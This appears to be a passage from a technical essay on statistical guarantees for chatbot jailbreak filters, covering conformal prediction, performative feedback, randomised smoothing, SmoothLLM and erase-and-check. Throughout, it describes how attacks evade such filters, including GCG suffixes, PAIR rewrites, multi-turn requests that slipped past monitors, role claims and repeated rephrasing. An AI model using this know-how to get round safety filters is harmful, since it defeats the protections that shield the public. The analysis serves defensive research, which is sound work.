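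| Task | Ordinary method, plain model | Ordinary method, retrained model | Strategic method, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | 57% | 76% | 90–91% |
| Spam | 15% | 40% | 90–91% |
| Online sellers | 44% | 64% | 89% |

Retraining helped but did not restore the guarantee. The strategic method did restore it, but with larger prediction sets. For spam, which has only two labels, the average set grew by 1.06 labels, or by 0.38 with the retrained model. The company's filter blocks any prompt whose set contains both labels, so larger sets mean more refusals for harmless users.

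Protection depends on how closely the list matches the alterations users actually make. When simulated users made more rounds of random search than the calibration allowed for, coverage generally fell below the target, unless the calibration already allowed for so many rounds that further search gained little. Csillag and colleagues also prove that coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the true alteration and the closest one on the list. If each alteration is a fixed rule, this distance is 1 even when the rule is only slightly wrong, and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens, for example, if the company expects users to add one particular sentence about being a nurse and they add a different one. Random alterations overlap more, so the paper recommends them.

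### Loosening the filter in small steps

A company that can't list the alterations may still be able to limit how fast users respond. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a setting so strict that it causes no losses, such as blocking everything, and loosen it one deployment at a time. Let λ be the strictness of the next deployment and λ₀ that of the current one. After collecting labelled data under λ₀, the operator chooses the smallest λ for which

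estimated loss at λ + margin for sampling error + τ(λ₀ − λ) ≤ α.

The estimate comes from users responding to the current setting, and some of them will behave differently under a looser one. The last term allows for this by growing with the size of the step, at a rate τ that the operator chooses.

Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 1, τ is 0.5, and the limit is a 1% miss rate. If the estimated miss rate at a looser setting is 0.2% and the sampling margin is 0.3 percentage points, that leaves 0.5 points for the users' response. The company may then lower the strictness by at most 0.01 before it has to collect new data.

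The procedure stops when the steps become too small to be worthwhile. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays within α at every deployment along the way, and the final setting is not much stricter than necessary. They assume that losses never rise as the setting becomes stricter and that τ is at least γ, the fastest rate at which the distribution of losses can change as the strictness changes. The operator usually doesn't know γ and has to estimate it from knowledge of the field.

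They tested the procedure on credit applications. A model automatically approved applicants whose predicted risk of serious late payment was low enough and sent the rest to human reviewers. Each simulated applicant could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 and did so whenever that was enough for approval. The limit allowed 30% of applicants to be both approved automatically and seriously late. This is loose, since approving everyone would have given about 50%. With 2,000 applications per round, the final setting met the limit whenever τ was at least 1.38, the highest value of γ that the team's checks supported. It also met the limit at some lower values of τ, including 0.5. A higher τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

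A company that cares mainly about the most harmful failures could use a version that limits the average of the worst 10% of losses. In that version, τ must be ten times as large for the same γ, and the credit test used 10,000 applications per round.

### A guarantee for the state that retraining reaches

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, seek a guarantee for the stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model. They measure sensitivity with total variation distance instead of the earth mover's distance. A distribution map is L-sensitive if

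TV( D(f), D(g) ) ≤ L × d(f, g) for every pair of predictors f and g,

where d is a chosen distance between predictors. The value of L depends on this choice, since doubling every distance halves L. In the coin example, with distance measured as the difference between two predictions, L is 0.2.

In a lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the applicant's chance of default, multiplied by the highest density of credit scores. L is large if loans strongly affect repayment or if many applicants have scores close to the cut-off, where a small change in the rule reverses many decisions.

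Suppose repeated retraining has produced a predictor f̂ that lies within a distance r of the stable predictor f*. The company deploys f̂, collects fresh labelled examples, and sets a threshold by split conformal prediction. The paper's transfer theorem states that the resulting sets cover the right answer at the stable point with probability at least

1 − α − L × r.

The proof starts with the calibration examples and the next example all coming from D(f̂), so split conformal prediction gives coverage of at least 1 − α under D(f̂). As with any other shift, coverage under D(f̂) and D(f*) can differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is at most L × r. If L is 0.5 and r is 0.01, coverage drops by at most half a percentage point, so a company that wants 99% coverage would calibrate for 99.5%. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and has no separate confidence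 level.

The calibration data have to be fresh. In a test with credit data, Mahrous and Di Pietro compared their method with ordinary split conformal prediction calibrated on records from before deployment. As simulated applicants manipulated their features more, the ordinary method's coverage fell well below its 90% target. Their method's coverage stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider.

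This theory doesn't fully cover a filter with a threshold, because its distribution map depends on the predictor but not on the threshold that the company sets in the last step. Chatbot users respond to what the filter blocks, which depends on the threshold, so changing the threshold can change their prompts again. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because their map depends directly on the threshold.

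### Why no general guarantee exists when L is 1 or more

If L is at least 1, no method can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and useful prediction sets for every L-sensitive map, however much data it has. The proof constructs two scenarios that are almost indistinguishable until retraining is complete.

A model predicts the probability of an event in two hypothetical worlds. In the first, the true probability is always one percentage point higher than the prediction, up to 99%. In the second, it is always one point lower, down to 1%. If a company starts with a prediction of 50%, the event happens 51% of the time in the first world and 49% of the time in the second. Each time the company retrains the model on plenty of data, the prediction rises by a point in the first world until it reaches 99%, and falls by a point in the second until it reaches 1%.

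A set that contains only "yes" is right 99% of the time at the stable point of the first world, but wrong 99% of the time in the second. The company therefore has to know which world it is in. With enough data it could detect a gap of one point, but in the proof the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of examples. No method can then reliably tell the worlds apart, and the only set that is safe in both contains both "yes" and "no".

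Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated these worlds with up to 100,000 examples. With 5,000 or more, their method failed every time, almost always by returning both answers. A filter that did the same would block everything. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every map with L at or above 1, but a company that knew more about its users could still succeed with some of those maps.

### How much more data feedback requires

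When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs more data. Suppose the true probability of an event is a + L × prediction. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L). If the company misjudges a by one point, its first prediction is off by one point, which shifts the true probability by L points, which shifts the next prediction, and so on. The total error is 1 + L + L² + …, or 1/(1 − L) points.

To keep the final error at its level without feedback, the company has to estimate a more precisely by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the company needs 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this increase the price of performativity, and they prove that no informative method can avoid it. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic terms, a method for smooth, strongly curved losses needs no more data than this when β/γ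 is close to 1. Their method for more general models may need 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data.

| L | Data needed, best case | Data needed, general method | 300 examples become (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 300 |
| 0.5 | 4× | 8× | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 11× | 37× | 3,300 |
| 0.9 | 100× | 1,000× | 30,000 |

These factors describe how the required sample size grows, but they leave out constants. In simulations with a 90% target, Mahrous and Di Pietro looked for the smallest sample that kept coverage within two percentage points of the target. The results roughly followed 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives 204 examples without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,286 at L = 0.7. The increases were smaller than 4 and 11 times because the 97 in the formula does not depend on feedback.

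Time may be a tighter limit than data. The general method retrains for about ln(n)/ln(1/L) rounds, where n is the total number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is 14 rounds at L = 0.5 and 88 at L = 0.9. If users take a month to adjust to each new filter, 88 rounds take more than seven years.

### When changing an input has a quadratic cost

Mahrous and Di Pietro connect L to the cost of changing an input with an example. A classifier accepts an input x, a list of numbers, if its score θᵀx is at least zero. Each user wants a high score but pays a cost proportional to the square of the distance moved, and so chooses x′ to minimise

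−θᵀx′ + c‖x′ − x‖².

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives −θ + 2c(x′ − x) = 0 and therefore

x′ = x + θ/(2c).

Every user moves by the same amount in the same direction, including those the classifier would have accepted anyway. If θ is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 2.5, each user moves by (0.12, 0.16), which raises the score by 0.2. If c is 0.5, the score rises by 1. When the operator changes θ, users' positions shift by 1/(2c) times the change, so the population responds more when inputs are easier to change (smaller c).

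Mahrous and Di Pietro take this rate of change as L. However, the rate only measures how far users move their inputs, and total variation distance also depends on how spread out those inputs are. If the original features follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, L is about 0.4/(2cσ). With c at 2.5, that is 0.08 when σ is 1 but 0.8 when σ is 0.1. If all users start from the same few inputs, even a tiny move takes them to inputs that had zero probability before. The total variation distance is then 1, and no finite L works. A company using the theory therefore needs to know how its users' inputs are distributed and how hard those inputs are to change.

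### Do jailbreakers fit the model?

The company doesn't know how much effort a jailbreaker spends, or how much usefulness they lose, by changing a prompt. Hardt and colleagues assume that both players know this, which is plausible in their spam example. A spammer who removes the link to malware gets past the filter but loses the purpose of the message, whereas a jailbreaker can often change every word and keep the purpose. The effort also varies between people and over time. Testers can estimate the effort a particular attack takes, but it falls to almost nothing once somebody automates the attack or posts it on a forum.

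Hiding the filter's rules makes it harder for users to know which changes will work and for the operator to predict what users will do. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), users can only estimate the classifier, and the operator doesn't know what they have concluded. The paper finds that the operator can be misled by assuming that users respond to the true classifier. The rules may also not stay secret, since Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work them out from the classifier's decisions.

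The theory also requires that small changes in the filter cause only small changes in the prompts, and jailbreakers can easily violate this. For the filter that misses 50 of 10,000 equally likely attack prompts, suppose half of all attackers have come to use the same missed prompt. When the company blocks it, the new filter differs from the old one on 0.01% of the original prompts, but half of all attacks have to change. If the distance between filters is the share of original prompts on which they disagree, L is at least 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000.

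Even the orderly users in Hardt and colleagues' game can cause such jumps. They make the change that takes the least effort and still works, so many of them stop just below the threshold. If 6% of attacks are there and the company lowers the threshold slightly, all of them have to change. Li and colleagues' procedure has the same problem, because one new jailbreak can sharply raise the miss rate after a tiny step, and no moderate τ would cover that increase.

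Retraining may not settle either. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. But jailbreakers remember what worked and tell others, so a company that goes back to last year's filter will face attackers who have had a year to study it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys models in which the next distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the filter. These can represent gradual adaptation, but their equilibria still require users to eventually stop adapting, and an attacker looking for one success has no reason to stop before finding it.

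Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. A chatbot pilot measures only how its participants responded during the weeks it ran. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no distribution map collected from real deployments, and the experiments behind all three guarantees used simulated responses.

The assumption that best fits jailbreakers is that changing the input doesn't change its correct label. A request for nerve agent instructions is still harmful when it is written as a poem, and a false claim to be a nurse changes the filter's input but not the correct label. The assumption can fail, since an attacker may ask about a weaker poison instead, or disguise a request so heavily that the chatbot's answer is useless. The company also has to pay people to label the reworded prompts, because a filter that could label them reliably would not need calibrating.

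Strategic Conformal Prediction is therefore the easiest of the three methods to adapt to jailbreakers. It needs a list of possible rewordings and requires that rewording a prompt not change its label, but it doesn't require an equilibrium or knowledge of how much effort each rewording takes. Its weak point is that attackers can use a rewording missing from the company's list.

### Users who rephrase after a refusal

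Ordinary users who try again in other words fit the theory much better. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) studies responses that depend on a model's predictions, not its internal parameters, which is realistic for people who see only whether a prompt passed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model of behaviour from this work, in which rejected loan applicants replace some of their features with those of randomly chosen other people. Applied to prompts, with the whole prompt replaced, it gives a new probability for each prompt z:

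new probability of z = p(z) × (1 − g(z) + C),

where p(z) is its original probability, g(z) is the chance that the filter blocks it, and C is the average chance of a block. Blocked prompts become rarer, and all prompts gain a little from users who are trying again.

This response is smooth. If a share s of blocked users rephrase their prompts and the rest leave theirs unchanged, two filters that disagree on a share d of the original prompts lead to prompt distributions at most s × d apart, so L is at most s. If half of the blocked users rephrase, L is at most 0.5, and the company should plan for about four times as much data. If 70% rephrase, it should plan for about 11 times as much.

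Most of these users are harmless, so the strongest case for the theory concerns refusals more than missed attacks. If a filter blocks 5% of harmless prompts and every blocked user tries once more at random, 0.25% of the final prompts are refused. Retries also help casual attackers. If the filter misses 1% of attacks and every blocked attacker tries once more at random, 1.99% of the final attack prompts pass.

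The company can allow for this by calibrating on prompts collected after the filter went live, which include second attempts. This works as long as users keep rephrasing in the same way. But after a first refusal, a determined jailbreaker chooses the wording that seems most likely to pass. That wording isn't a random draw from the usual prompts, and the company's sample may contain nothing like it.

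## Guarantees against every rewording in a defined set

A jailbreaker can choose a wording that the company's calibration set doesn't contain. The company can try to prepare for this by certifying every rewording in a stated set, including those it has never sampled. The guarantee then covers the worst rewording in the set, but it still holds only on average over the prompts that people start from.

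### The worst edit of a random prompt

Let B(x) be the set of alternatives to a prompt x that the guarantee has to cover, such as every version with up to five changed words. Adversarial risk is the expected loss when an adversary replaces each input with the worst alternative in its set:

R_B = E[ max of ℓ(x′) over all x′ in B(x) ], for x drawn at random from P.

For the filter, R_B is the probability that a random attack has at least one version in B(x) that passes. It can be far higher than the ordinary miss rate. If the filter misses each version independently with probability 0.5%, the chance that at least one version passes is 9.5% for an attack with 20 versions and 99.3% for an attack with 1,000.

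Only the edit is adversarial in this definition. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) defines robust coverage in the same way, with the original input drawn from a fixed distribution and the guarantee covering every altered version of it. If R_B is 1%, one attack in 100 may still have a version that passes, and an attacker who can also choose the starting prompt will look for such an attack.

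### How much data the guarantee needs

Each calibration attack either has a passing version or doesn't, so for a finished filter the company can count those that do and compute the usual Clopper–Pearson bound. If none of 300 attacks has a passing version, the adversarial risk is at most 1% at 95% confidence.

Checking every version is difficult because there are so many. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 50 tokens has about 2.5 million versions with one changed token and about 3 trillion with two. Testers can search this set for a failure, but if they find none, one may still exist, so their count of vulnerable attacks may be too low. For a certificate to be valid, the count must never be too low, and guaranteeing that requires a proof about the whole set.

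A company that trains and certifies on the same examples may also need more data. One type of bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the filters a developer could have trained can fit random labels. With probability at least 1 − β, every such filter satisfies

R_B ≤ R̂_B + 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses) + √( ln(1/β) / 2n ),

where R̂_B is the average worst-case loss on the n training examples. Taking the worst case can increase the complexity. Suppose a filter's score is a weighted sum of d features, and an attacker can shift each feature by up to r. The attacker can then lower the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, so every extra feature offers another way to attack. Dong Yin, Kannan Ramchandran and Peter Bartlett showed in 2019 that the complexity then includes a term proportional to r√(d/n) if the developer limits only the sum of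 the squared weights. To keep that term constant, the amount of data has to grow in proportion to the number of features.

The simple PAC-Bayes bound based on the length of a model's code keeps the same form, because its proof requires only a loss between 0 and 1. But the company now has to add the complexity term to the share of training examples for which the model fails on at least one version. This share is usually higher than the ordinary error rate and much harder to compute.

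Robust learning can take far more data than ordinary learning. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for two classes of normally distributed inputs. In their setting, one training example can be enough for an accurate ordinary classifier, but the number needed for a classifier that withstands small changes to every feature grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

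### When failures can't be ruled out

Some theorems show that most inputs must be close to one on which the system fails. A version for text follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity is likely to be from its average when no single random variable affects it much.

Suppose attacks are strings of 200 tokens, each token drawn independently, and the filter misses 1% of them. For each string, count the fewest tokens that must change to produce one the filter misses. Changing one token alters this count by at most one. The inequality implies that the count is at most about 21 on average, and at most 42 for 99% of strings. Reducing the miss rate to one in a million raises the limit on the average only to 37.

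Real prompts violate the independence assumption, since independently drawn tokens produce gibberish. Changing 42 of 200 tokens could also turn one request into a different one. The theorem shows why a low error rate is weak evidence of robustness, but it doesn't prove that any actual filter has a failure near most prompts or provide a method for finding one.

Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can jailbreak a language model. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text, and the prompt as evidence about which source is active. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the bad source, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad source as under the good one. Ten such sentences make the odds about even, and 20 make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad source. If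 safety training only reduces the bad source's initial share, attackers can overcome it with longer prompts. The proof assumes that the model keeps behaving like this mixture and that attackers can write prompts of any length. It does not cover systems with a strict length limit or a separate filter.

In 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models have harmful prompts that no filter with much less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the chatbot has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The theorem wouldn't apply if the company gave the filter as much computing power as the chatbot, but that would be expensive.

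### Averaging over random noise

The company doesn't need to check every version if it can prove that the score changes little within B(x). Randomised smoothing ensures this for any model by averaging its score over random alterations of the input. Two nearby inputs share most of their alterations, so their average scores are close.

The method works most naturally for images, which are lists of numbers. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number and takes the model's average score, which lies between 0 and 1. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most r, then

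Φ⁻¹(new average) ≤ Φ⁻¹(old average) + r/σ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the shift is at most 0.5. An average of 0.50 can then rise to at most 0.69, and an average of 0.90 to at most 0.96.

These are small changes to an image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 3,072 values, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Within a distance of 0.25, an attacker can change every value by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

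In 2021, Asaf Gendler and colleagues used this inequality to make conformal prediction robust. They took Φ⁻¹ of the averaged score as their score and raised the usual threshold τ by r/σ, which is 0.5 in the example above. The right answer scores at or below τ on the original image with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, it also scores at or below the raised threshold on every altered image within distance r, so this too has probability at least 1 − α.

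*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) found that this guarantee was invalid in practice. Nobody can compute the exact average for a large model, so the 2021 method estimated it from a sample of noisy copies. But the inequality limits the change only in the exact average, and the method did not account for errors in the estimate.

To repair it, Yan and colleagues use the estimate itself as the score. Calibration still works, because scores remain exchangeable when independent noise is added to them. They then add two margins, one for the original image and one for the altered image, to allow for the difference between the estimates and the exact averages. With N noisy copies, each margin is √( ln(1/β) / 2N ) and is too small with probability at most β, so the method calibrates for coverage of 1 − α + 2β.

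The margins can make the result useless. With 1,024 copies and β = 0.001, each margin is 0.058. The first margin raises a threshold of 0.90 on the averaged score to 0.958, the shift for the attack raises it to 0.987, and the second margin raises it to 1.045. No score can exceed 1, so every prediction set then contains every label. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by transforming the scores so that fewer of them fall near the threshold.

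### Smaller sets and fewer copies

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) replaces random noise with a neural network verifier, a program that computes limits on a network's output for all inputs within a given distance of a given input. One version of the method runs the verifier on each new image and includes in the prediction set every label that could have scored below the threshold. The other runs it on the calibration images and sets the threshold from their worst possible scores, much as Strategic Conformal Prediction does with users' likely alterations.

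The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 images that an attack program had altered by a distance of at most 0.03. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.72 |
| Repaired smoothing | 100% | 10 |
| Repaired smoothing with transformed scores | 98.3% | 8.36 |
| Verifier on new images | 98.6% | 4.45 |
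| Verifier on calibration images | 99.5% | 5.02 |

The attack brought ordinary coverage only about two percentage points below the target, while the guarantees at least doubled the size of the sets. The robust methods have to allow for the worst image within the permitted distance, which the attack program may not have found. Their coverage of 98% or more suggests that their limits are also loose.

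Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. Exact verification becomes infeasible for large networks, and faster approximations give limits too loose to use. Language models are many times larger than any network in these tests.

Later smoothing methods need less computation. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) obtains tighter limits by using the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only its average. It also covers binary data, where B(x) limits how many zeros and how many ones an attacker may flip. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) simplifies the calculation by counting how many noisy copies score above a cut-off, which allows it to use the Clopper–Pearson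 bound. This method needs about 150 copies per CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10,000 for earlier methods, and at the same small distance its sets are half the size of the verifier's.

The single-sample method from *One Sample is Enough* needs just one noisy copy. It limits the loss of coverage for the whole procedure, without trying to estimate the average score of each image. If coverage on unaltered images is c, coverage under attack is at least

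Φ( Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ ).

To guarantee 90% coverage with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a developer calibrates for 96.3%. To guarantee 99%, the developer calibrates for 99.76%, which raises the minimum number of calibration examples from 99 to 424.

Its prediction sets are about as large as those of the counting method with 64 to 128 copies. With a large image model, Zargarbashi and colleagues processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while the counting method with 128 copies took almost six hours. However, the guarantee holds only on average over fresh noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can find an alteration that defeats the guarantee. With fresh noise, the prediction set for the same image varies considerably from run to run, so someone who resubmits it may get a different decision.

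### Voting over scrambled prompts

Words can't be shifted by a numerical amount such as 0.25, so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise. SmoothLLM, a three-step method that Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes characters at random. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), Kumarappan and Mehrotra credit it with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each.
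2. Send every copy to the chatbot and check whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. Return a reply that agrees with the majority of these verdicts.

The defence targets attacks such as GCG, which automatically searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes a model comply with a request when added to the end of it. Changing a few of these characters often breaks the attack.

If each copy independently produces a safe reply with probability p, and N is odd, the probability that most replies are safe is

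the sum of C(N, t) × pᵗ × (1 − p)^(N−t), for t from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With nine copies and p = 0.8, the result is 0.98. Voting helps only if single copies are usually safe, though. With p = 0.4, the majority is safe just 27% of the time, so nine copies are worse than one.

The certificate therefore depends on a lower limit for p. The original version assumed that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that the success rate of attacks declined exponentially rather than dropping abruptly to zero. They replaced the assumption with a (k, ε) version, in which a string with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε.

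In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, including an attack string of 100, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This falls below 5% at k = 6, so they set ε to 0.05. At least six of the 24 changes land in the attack string about 97.8% of the time. Each copy is then safe with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 0.93. Three copies would meet the example's 95% target, and the ten copies in the paper give more than 99.99%.

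The vote is the strongest part of this argument, but the fitted curve is weak because it averages over many attacks. If a 5% success rate means that every attack survives scrambling one time in 20, voting nearly eliminates the risk. But if it means that one attack in 20 survives almost every time, that attack will almost always get past the vote too. The company would have to estimate k and ε separately for different attacks, and again for each model and type of scrambling. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR, which writes attacks in ordinary language, would need a higher k than GCG. They also assume that attackers don't adapt their strings to the random changes.

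### Edits and meaning

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM and PAIR, both of which Robey worked on. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another model complies. Its prompts don't rely on a string of odd characters that small changes would break, and they keep their meaning despite many spelling mistakes.

The number of edits between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "How do I cause an overdose?" and "How do I prevent an overdose?" differ by one word, but the filter should block only the first. Translating the first into French changes nearly every character but not the request. A set defined by a few edits therefore includes prompts that the filter should pass and excludes many that it should block. A user can also spread a request over several harmless-looking messages, so that no single prompt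 contains the attack.

Enlarging the set to include paraphrases and translations doesn't solve the problem. If every word can be replaced, B(x) contains every harmless prompt of the same length, so a filter with a guarantee over B(x) has to block them all. Restricting the set to synonyms avoids this but still leaves too many versions to check. A 20-word prompt with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, and a filter that checked a million per second would take three years. The set would still miss most paraphrases, because people also reorder, shorten and reframe what they write.

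Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested such defences against fluent attacks. They ran 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters. For each defence, they identified the assumption behind it and predicted, before looking at the results, what would happen if fluent attacks violated that assumption.

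One of the defences, erase-and-check, has a valid worst-case guarantee for text. It removes tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time up to a limit d, and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the defence blocks the prompt. When an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. Whatever tokens the attacker adds, the defence therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests with nothing appended.

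The table gives the average success rate of the single-prompt attacks.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt and voting | 16.00% |

The first two rows cover 600 conversations each, so the difference between them could easily be chance. None of these defences gave measurable protection, but the results don't establish that the defences made attacks more successful overall. Even without a defence, four of the six models refused every attack, so the averages depend mostly on the other two. The largest increase in attack success rate was for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. That could also be chance, since the audit made 30 such comparisons.

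The detailed results fit the predictions better than the averages alone do. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In each of the 1,800 runs, the filter classified the shortened versions as either all safe or all unsafe. Removing text from the end never uncovered a recognisable harmful request, because the request was spread through the whole prompt. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the attacks don't meet its condition.

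Requests spread over four messages succeeded 42.10% of the time, even with a program monitoring the conversation. These attacks differed from the single-prompt ones, so the success rates aren't comparable, but all six models failed on some of these conversations, including the four that had refused every single-prompt attack. The monitor didn't flag 87.9% of the successful attacks. Pratap and colleagues hadn't tuned any of the attacks to the defences, so even users who just copy prompts from the internet can fall outside these guarantees.

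### A semantic certificate that counts tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, call their method "Certified Semantic Smoothing". Its certificate covers token substitutions and doesn't measure meaning, despite the name. The method shows the model many random selections of the user's tokens, hiding the rest each time, and takes the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. Cheng and colleagues also train the model to recognise requests from these fragments.

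Suppose the user's text has N tokens, each selection keeps k of them, and an attacker changes R tokens. A selection avoids all the changed tokens with probability

ρ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

Selections that avoid the changes look exactly like selections from the original prompt, but the attacker might control the verdict on the rest. The attacker can therefore move a share of up to 1 − ρ from the winning verdict to the other, which shrinks the lead by up to 2(1 − ρ). The original lead has to be larger than that to guarantee that the verdict stays the same.

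The paper's proof reaches this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use a threshold of 1 − 2ρ, which is too low by one. This error invalidates the reported certificates at the setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend, in which the model sees 70% of the tokens. For example, if a model judges any text containing a certain word to be safe, changing one token to that word puts it in 70% of the selections. That is enough to win the vote, even if the model originally judged every selection unsafe. Since a lead cannot exceed 1, the correct condition requires more than half of the selections to avoid every changed token.

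The second column below applies that condition to a 100-token prompt with a unanimous original vote. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens kept | Most changed tokens the proof can cover | Median number the paper reports | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

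With a valid certificate for six changed tokens, the model would do barely better than guessing on the exam. The company could limit this loss of accuracy by using the fragments only for its filter and sending the full prompt to the chatbot, but the filter would still have to judge a request from a tenth of its words, and the certificate still wouldn't cover a translation of the request.

The method may still be a useful defence. When it kept 70% of tokens, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result comes from tests against one attack program and doesn't depend on the theorem.

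### Rewordings that the company can cover

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests more directly whether safety models give consistent scores to texts with the same meaning. A language model paraphrases a text, a second model discards paraphrases that change the meaning, and the safety model scores the rest. The paper also trains safety models to be more consistent. The test covers only the paraphrases it generates, so it can reveal inconsistency but can't certify that there is none.

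The company could turn a similar test into a distributional guarantee. It would generate 20 paraphrases of each of its 300 calibration attacks and run the filter on all 6,000. If the filter blocks every one, the company can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future attacks would get past the filter in any of 20 new paraphrases from the same generator. This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only the original wordings. But the test will almost certainly miss a wording that the generator produces once in a million attempts, and an attacker may find that wording by other means.

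For some changes, the company can get an exact guarantee with almost no extra computation. Before filtering, its software can convert text to lower case, delete invisible characters, and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones. All prompts that reduce to the same text then get the same decision, so if the filter blocks the original, it blocks every variation. If the filter blocks all 300 calibration attacks, the 1% certificate covers every such variation of future attacks from P. Paraphrases are harder to reduce to a standard form because the software would have to work out what a prompt is asking for, and a program that could do this reliably would already do most of what the company needs from the filter.

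## From failure per attempt to failure per attacker

The 1% certificate limits how often the filter misses an attack prompt, but the company probably cares more about how many attackers succeed. If each attacker can send 100 prompts and the filter misses 1% of attack prompts, the share of attackers who succeed could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, even if none of them learns from the refusals.

### A hundred tries at one goal

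Suppose each attacker has one goal, such as the recipe for a particular poison, and keeps sending freshly worded prompts until one passes. Let p be the probability that a random prompt for that goal gets through. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Some goals are easier than others, so the average over attackers is

success rate per attacker = 1 − E[ (1 − p)ᴺ ].

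The certificate limits only the average of p, here 1%. The success rate is lowest when the filter passes every prompt for 1% of goals and none for the rest. Attackers with the vulnerable goals succeed on their first attempt and the others never succeed, so the rate stays at 1% for any N. It can't be lower, because (1 − p)ᴺ is at most 1 − p.

The success rate is highest when every goal has the same p, which gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve (1 − p)ᴺ bends upwards, so its average over unequal goals is at least as high as its value at the average p. The table shows both extremes and two cases between them.

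| Where the misses are | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goals, p = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Half of goals, p = 2% | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| A tenth of goals, p = 10% | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One goal in 100, p = 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the shortfall below the top row a "correlation tax", because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together.

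An attacker who would accept any forbidden answer doesn't face this disadvantage, because each prompt can have a new goal as well as a new wording. Each prompt is then a fresh draw from P, and 100 such draws produce at least one success 63% of the time, however the misses are distributed.

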